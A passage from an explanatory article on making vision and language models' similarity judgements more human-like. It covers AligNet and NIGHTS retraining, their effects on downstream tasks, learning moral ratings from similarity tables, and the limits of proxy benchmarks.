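Suppose the teacher gives 80%, 10% and 10%, and the student 40%, 30% and 30%. Both choose the same odd one out, but the loss is 0.33. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training changes all of the student's parameters and adds a penalty for moving them far from their original values.

### More agreement with people

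The researchers needed human answers that had not been used in the training, so they collected a new dataset called Levels. It contains odd-one-out answers from 473 people about ImageNet photographs, with five people answering each question. Each question shows either three broadly different things, three things from one category, or two things from one category and one from another.

The table gives the scores of three students before and after retraining. The student version of SigLIP is smaller than the teacher.

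| Questions | ViT-B | DINOv2 | SigLIP | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 35% → 60% | 51% → 62% | 43% → 63% | 67% |
| Levels, broadly different things | 36% → 68% | 57% → 69% | 47% → 68% | 62% |
| Levels, one category | 46% → 60% | 58% → 62% | 53% → 61% | 66% |
| Levels, boundary of a category | 89% → 94% | 90% → 93% | 82% → 94% | 89% |

Some scores exceed the human benchmark because the score and the benchmark measure different things. For Levels, the benchmark is how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four. One person's answer contains noise that a network trained on millions of triplets can average out. The retrained networks are therefore good at predicting the typical answer, but they don't necessarily judge similarity better than people do.

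The networks' uncertainty also became more closely related to how long people took to answer. For questions about broadly different things, the correlation rose from below 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.5. Agreement with people improved in other question formats too. In one study where people had arranged images on a screen, the correlation between the similarities in their arrangements and ViT-B's rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

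On one set of pair ratings, though, retraining helped with animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS contains too few examples of those three. An engineer who wanted a network to judge kitchen layouts would probably have to collect answers about kitchens.

### Better results on other tasks, and what caused them

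To test the networks on tasks other than judging similarity, the researchers froze each one and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. With one labelled example per category, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising breeds of cats and dogs.

They also used the BREEDS benchmarks, in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. Every network improved on all four benchmarks. On the natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points and by as much as 9.5.

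Results were mixed for blurred or noisy images and for artistic renditions, where the SigLIP networks got slightly worse. SigLIP 2, a newer network that started stronger than SigLIP, still improved on most few-shot and BREEDS tests, but the effect on the other difficult images was negligible or negative. So the benefit may shrink as ordinary training improves.

The students may have made these gains because their teacher was large and capable, rather than because it agreed with people. The researchers checked this by repeating the procedure with the original version of the teacher, which hadn't been fitted to human answers.

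Without the human answers, most of the gain in agreement disappeared. SigLIP reached 46% on THINGS, compared with 63% in the full version. But most of the gain in learning from one example remained. The full version did better in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. So the human answers helped with learning from few examples, but they account for only a small part of the retrained networks' improvement over the originals.

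The choice of triplets also mattered. The students were substantially worse at learning from one example when the three images were chosen at random from ImageNet than when they were chosen using clusters. Triplets based on ImageNet's own category labels worked just as well as those based on clusters.

On BREEDS, the human answers may have contributed more. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that some students outperformed their teacher on one of the four benchmarks, and that even the teacher improved when they retrained it on its own triplets. But the same results could come from the clusters, which group images into broad kinds. Running BREEDS on the version without human answers would separate the two explanations.

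### Which tasks gain and which lose

AligNet teaches networks about broad categories. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a different kind of similarity in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* Their human answers came from NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. The images in a triplet show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects, and people choose which of two is more like the third. NIGHTS keeps only triplets that at least six people judged and for which all of them chose the same image.

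The researchers retrained several networks on these answers and compared each with its original version.

| Task | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | better in 35 of 36 comparisons |
| Dividing an image into labelled regions | better in 16 of 20 |
| Estimating distance from the camera | better in 27 of 36 |
| Finding the same item of clothing in another photograph | better for all six networks |
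| Classifying natural photographs | often worse |

The gain in finding clothes was large. After retraining, one combination of three networks put the right item first 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%. The gain in counting surprised the researchers, but the images within many NIGHTS triplets show different numbers of objects, so people probably took number into account without being asked.

The datasets on which performance fell included those of flowers and pet breeds. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the retraining made it harder to separate categories that look alike. Two similar flowers can belong to different species, and a network that has learned to group similar-looking images may lose the small differences between them. AligNet improved DINOv2 on the same pet dataset, so making a network more human-like can help or hurt on the same task, depending on which similarities people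 judged.

To test whether any extra training would have the same effect, the researchers replaced NIGHTS with equally large sets of other triplets. Training on odd-one-out answers from THINGS made networks worse at counting and clothes retrieval. Training on judgements of distorted image patches, or on triplets made from ImageNet categories, changed little. A network's THINGS score would therefore be a poor guide to how well it counts objects.

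Later work has tried to avoid the losses or to find new uses. In *Beginning With You*, Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025) trained a CLIP network on the human triplets from NIGHTS before, rather than after, training it on a large collection of images in the normal way. Without further adjustment, it did better than usual across 29 classification and two retrieval benchmarks. Perhaps the later training restored the fine distinctions that retraining on NIGHTS tends to blur. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that networks retrained on human judgements make it easier to work out from brain recordings what somebody was looking at.

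### Learning what people value

Unlike counting and classification, which have correct answers, the coffee robot's task is to learn what its owner wants. In the *SIRL* study, an embedding built from similarity answers predicted people's preferences better than a random embedding did. Wynn and colleagues asked more broadly whether machines whose similarity judgements are more like people's learn human values faster and make fewer harmful mistakes while doing so.

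In one study, researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also took a table of similarities from each of sixteen embedding models and four versions of GPT.

A simple learning program then used one of these tables to predict the ratings. In essence, it assumes that similar actions have similar ratings. Suppose it has learned that stealing candy is rated 20 and returning a lost wallet 90, and now considers borrowing a bicycle without asking. If its table gives the bicycle a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.2 to the wallet, a weighted average predicts

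$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 90 = 34,$$

and the program will probably avoid the action. With similarities of 0.3 and 0.7, the prediction would be 69, and the program might try it. The actual method also takes account of how similar the known actions are to each other.

At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions and received that action's rating with a little random noise. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Programs whose tables agreed better with people's similarity judgements chose actions with higher ratings in both phases. They also chose fewer actions rated below 50.

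The researchers repeated the experiment with ten kinds of rating, including fairness and honesty, each averaged over 20 people. Agreement with people's similarity judgements helped the program predict all the ratings of new actions except difficulty, where it made no significant difference, perhaps because what is hard for one person is easy for another. In a control where the reward was the number of characters in the description, people's similarity judgements were not the best guide to the reward.

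This evidence is cleaner than the correlations among vision networks. The learning program was the same every time and received only a table of similarities from each language model, so a more capable model couldn't do better for reasons unrelated to its table. Still, people who compare morally charged actions may judge similarity partly by how wrong the actions are. If so, a table that matches their judgements contains some of the ratings that the program is supposed to learn.

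That overlap was complete in the simulations that came before the study with people. The researchers calculated the "true" similarities from the morality scores themselves, then replaced some scores at random before giving the table to the program. The more scores they replaced, the worse the program did, and beyond a certain point it did worse than a program that ignored similarity altogether, so a poor representation can be more dangerous than none. But the simulations can't show whether similarities based on other features, such as height and distance from a laptop, would help as much.

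The mathematics behind the study also suggests that errors in the similarities between old and new actions do more harm than equally large errors among the old ones, and the experiment with people's ratings showed the same pattern. For the coffee robot, correctly judging how a new movement relates to familiar ones would matter more than correctly judging how the familiar ones relate to each other. A score based only on familiar movements would leave out the more important comparisons.

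Wynn and colleagues used ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, actions from a single category of ethical examples, and averages over many people. The owner of a robot would need it to learn their own values, but the study did not test whether a machine learns one person's values better when its similarity judgements match that person's.

### When people behave differently in the real task

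All these studies measure performance on benchmarks or ratings, which are themselves substitutes for real tasks. Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with photographs of meals show how much can change between a substitute and the real task. The table compares the 183 people who predicted the simulated AI's decisions with the 102 who made the decisions themselves, most of whom had its advice.

| Result | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
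|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanations by example | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred lists of ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Correct overall, examples against ingredients | no difference | no difference |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, examples against ingredients | 40% against 41% | 63% against 48% |

The substitute task reversed people's preferences and also did not show a practical advantage of examples, which helped people notice the AI's mistakes only when they were making the decision themselves. Even then, people preferred the lists of ingredients, with which they noticed fewer mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

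They attribute the difference to mental effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study its explanation, while someone judging a meal can just glance at the advice. In a smaller study that supports this, eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as had the participants who predicted the AI's answers. Thinking aloud had apparently made them pay more attention.

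The warning also applies to the human side of a similarity study. An owner who compares robot movements on a screen can replay them and inspect each path, but in the kitchen may notice only whether the coffee arrives without a spill. The answers given on a screen could include features that the owner never uses in the kitchen. Asking people to explain each answer might make this worse. *SIRL* couldn't detect such a difference, because even the preferences its participants gave were about movements on a screen.

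The parallel is weaker for machines, because a network doesn't save effort on real tasks. It computes the same embedding for an image whatever the purpose. If a network with a high similarity score fails in a kitchen, the more likely reasons are unfamiliar images or features that the questions did not cover. Buçinca and colleagues also measured how people react to explanations, while a similarity score measures how a machine groups things. Their experiment is a good reason to test the real task, but it doesn't show how likely a similarity score is to mislead.

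### When the score becomes a training target

The score can be a good guide to how a network does on real tasks if the network wasn't trained to raise it. In such networks, high agreement with people may be a sign of varied training data, which helps with many tasks. Training a network directly on similarity answers can raise its score without giving it the benefits of varied data.

Muttenthaler and colleagues provide the clearest example of networks with similar scores performing very differently on a task. They trained a network from random starting values on nothing but the teacher's triplets. It agreed with people almost as well as the retrained networks did on THINGS, and nearly as well on BREEDS. But when it had to learn the categories of ImageNet from one example each, it reached about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

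Training on human similarity judgements can also make networks worse at other tasks. When the researchers retrained networks directly on the human answers from THINGS, without a teacher, the networks almost always became worse at learning from one example. They had fitted the few photographs in THINGS too closely, and even on THINGS they scored lower than networks trained with AligNet. Sundaram and colleagues likewise found that too many steps of training on NIGHTS could reduce performance on other tasks.

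Even when retraining works, it makes the score less informative. The seven student networks in the main comparison scored between 35% and 51% on THINGS before retraining, and between 59% and 63% afterwards. The remaining differences are too small to help a manufacturer choose between the networks, though they still differ in what else they can do.

AligNet limits the damage with penalties that keep a network close to its original state, which preserves abilities that the similarity questions don't test. Researchers can also test the network with a different kind of question from the one used in training, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with Levels and the images arranged on a screen. This would expose a network that had learned only the format or the photographs, but not a gap that all the questions share, such as the absence of any movement over a laptop.

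More agreement with people isn't always the right aim, either. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that for problems such as protein folding, a machine needs to match the laws of physics, and people's similarity judgements may not help. A kitchen robot should group movements as its owner does, but it also has to distinguish a safe tilt of a full mug from one that spills it, whether or not the owner can see the difference.
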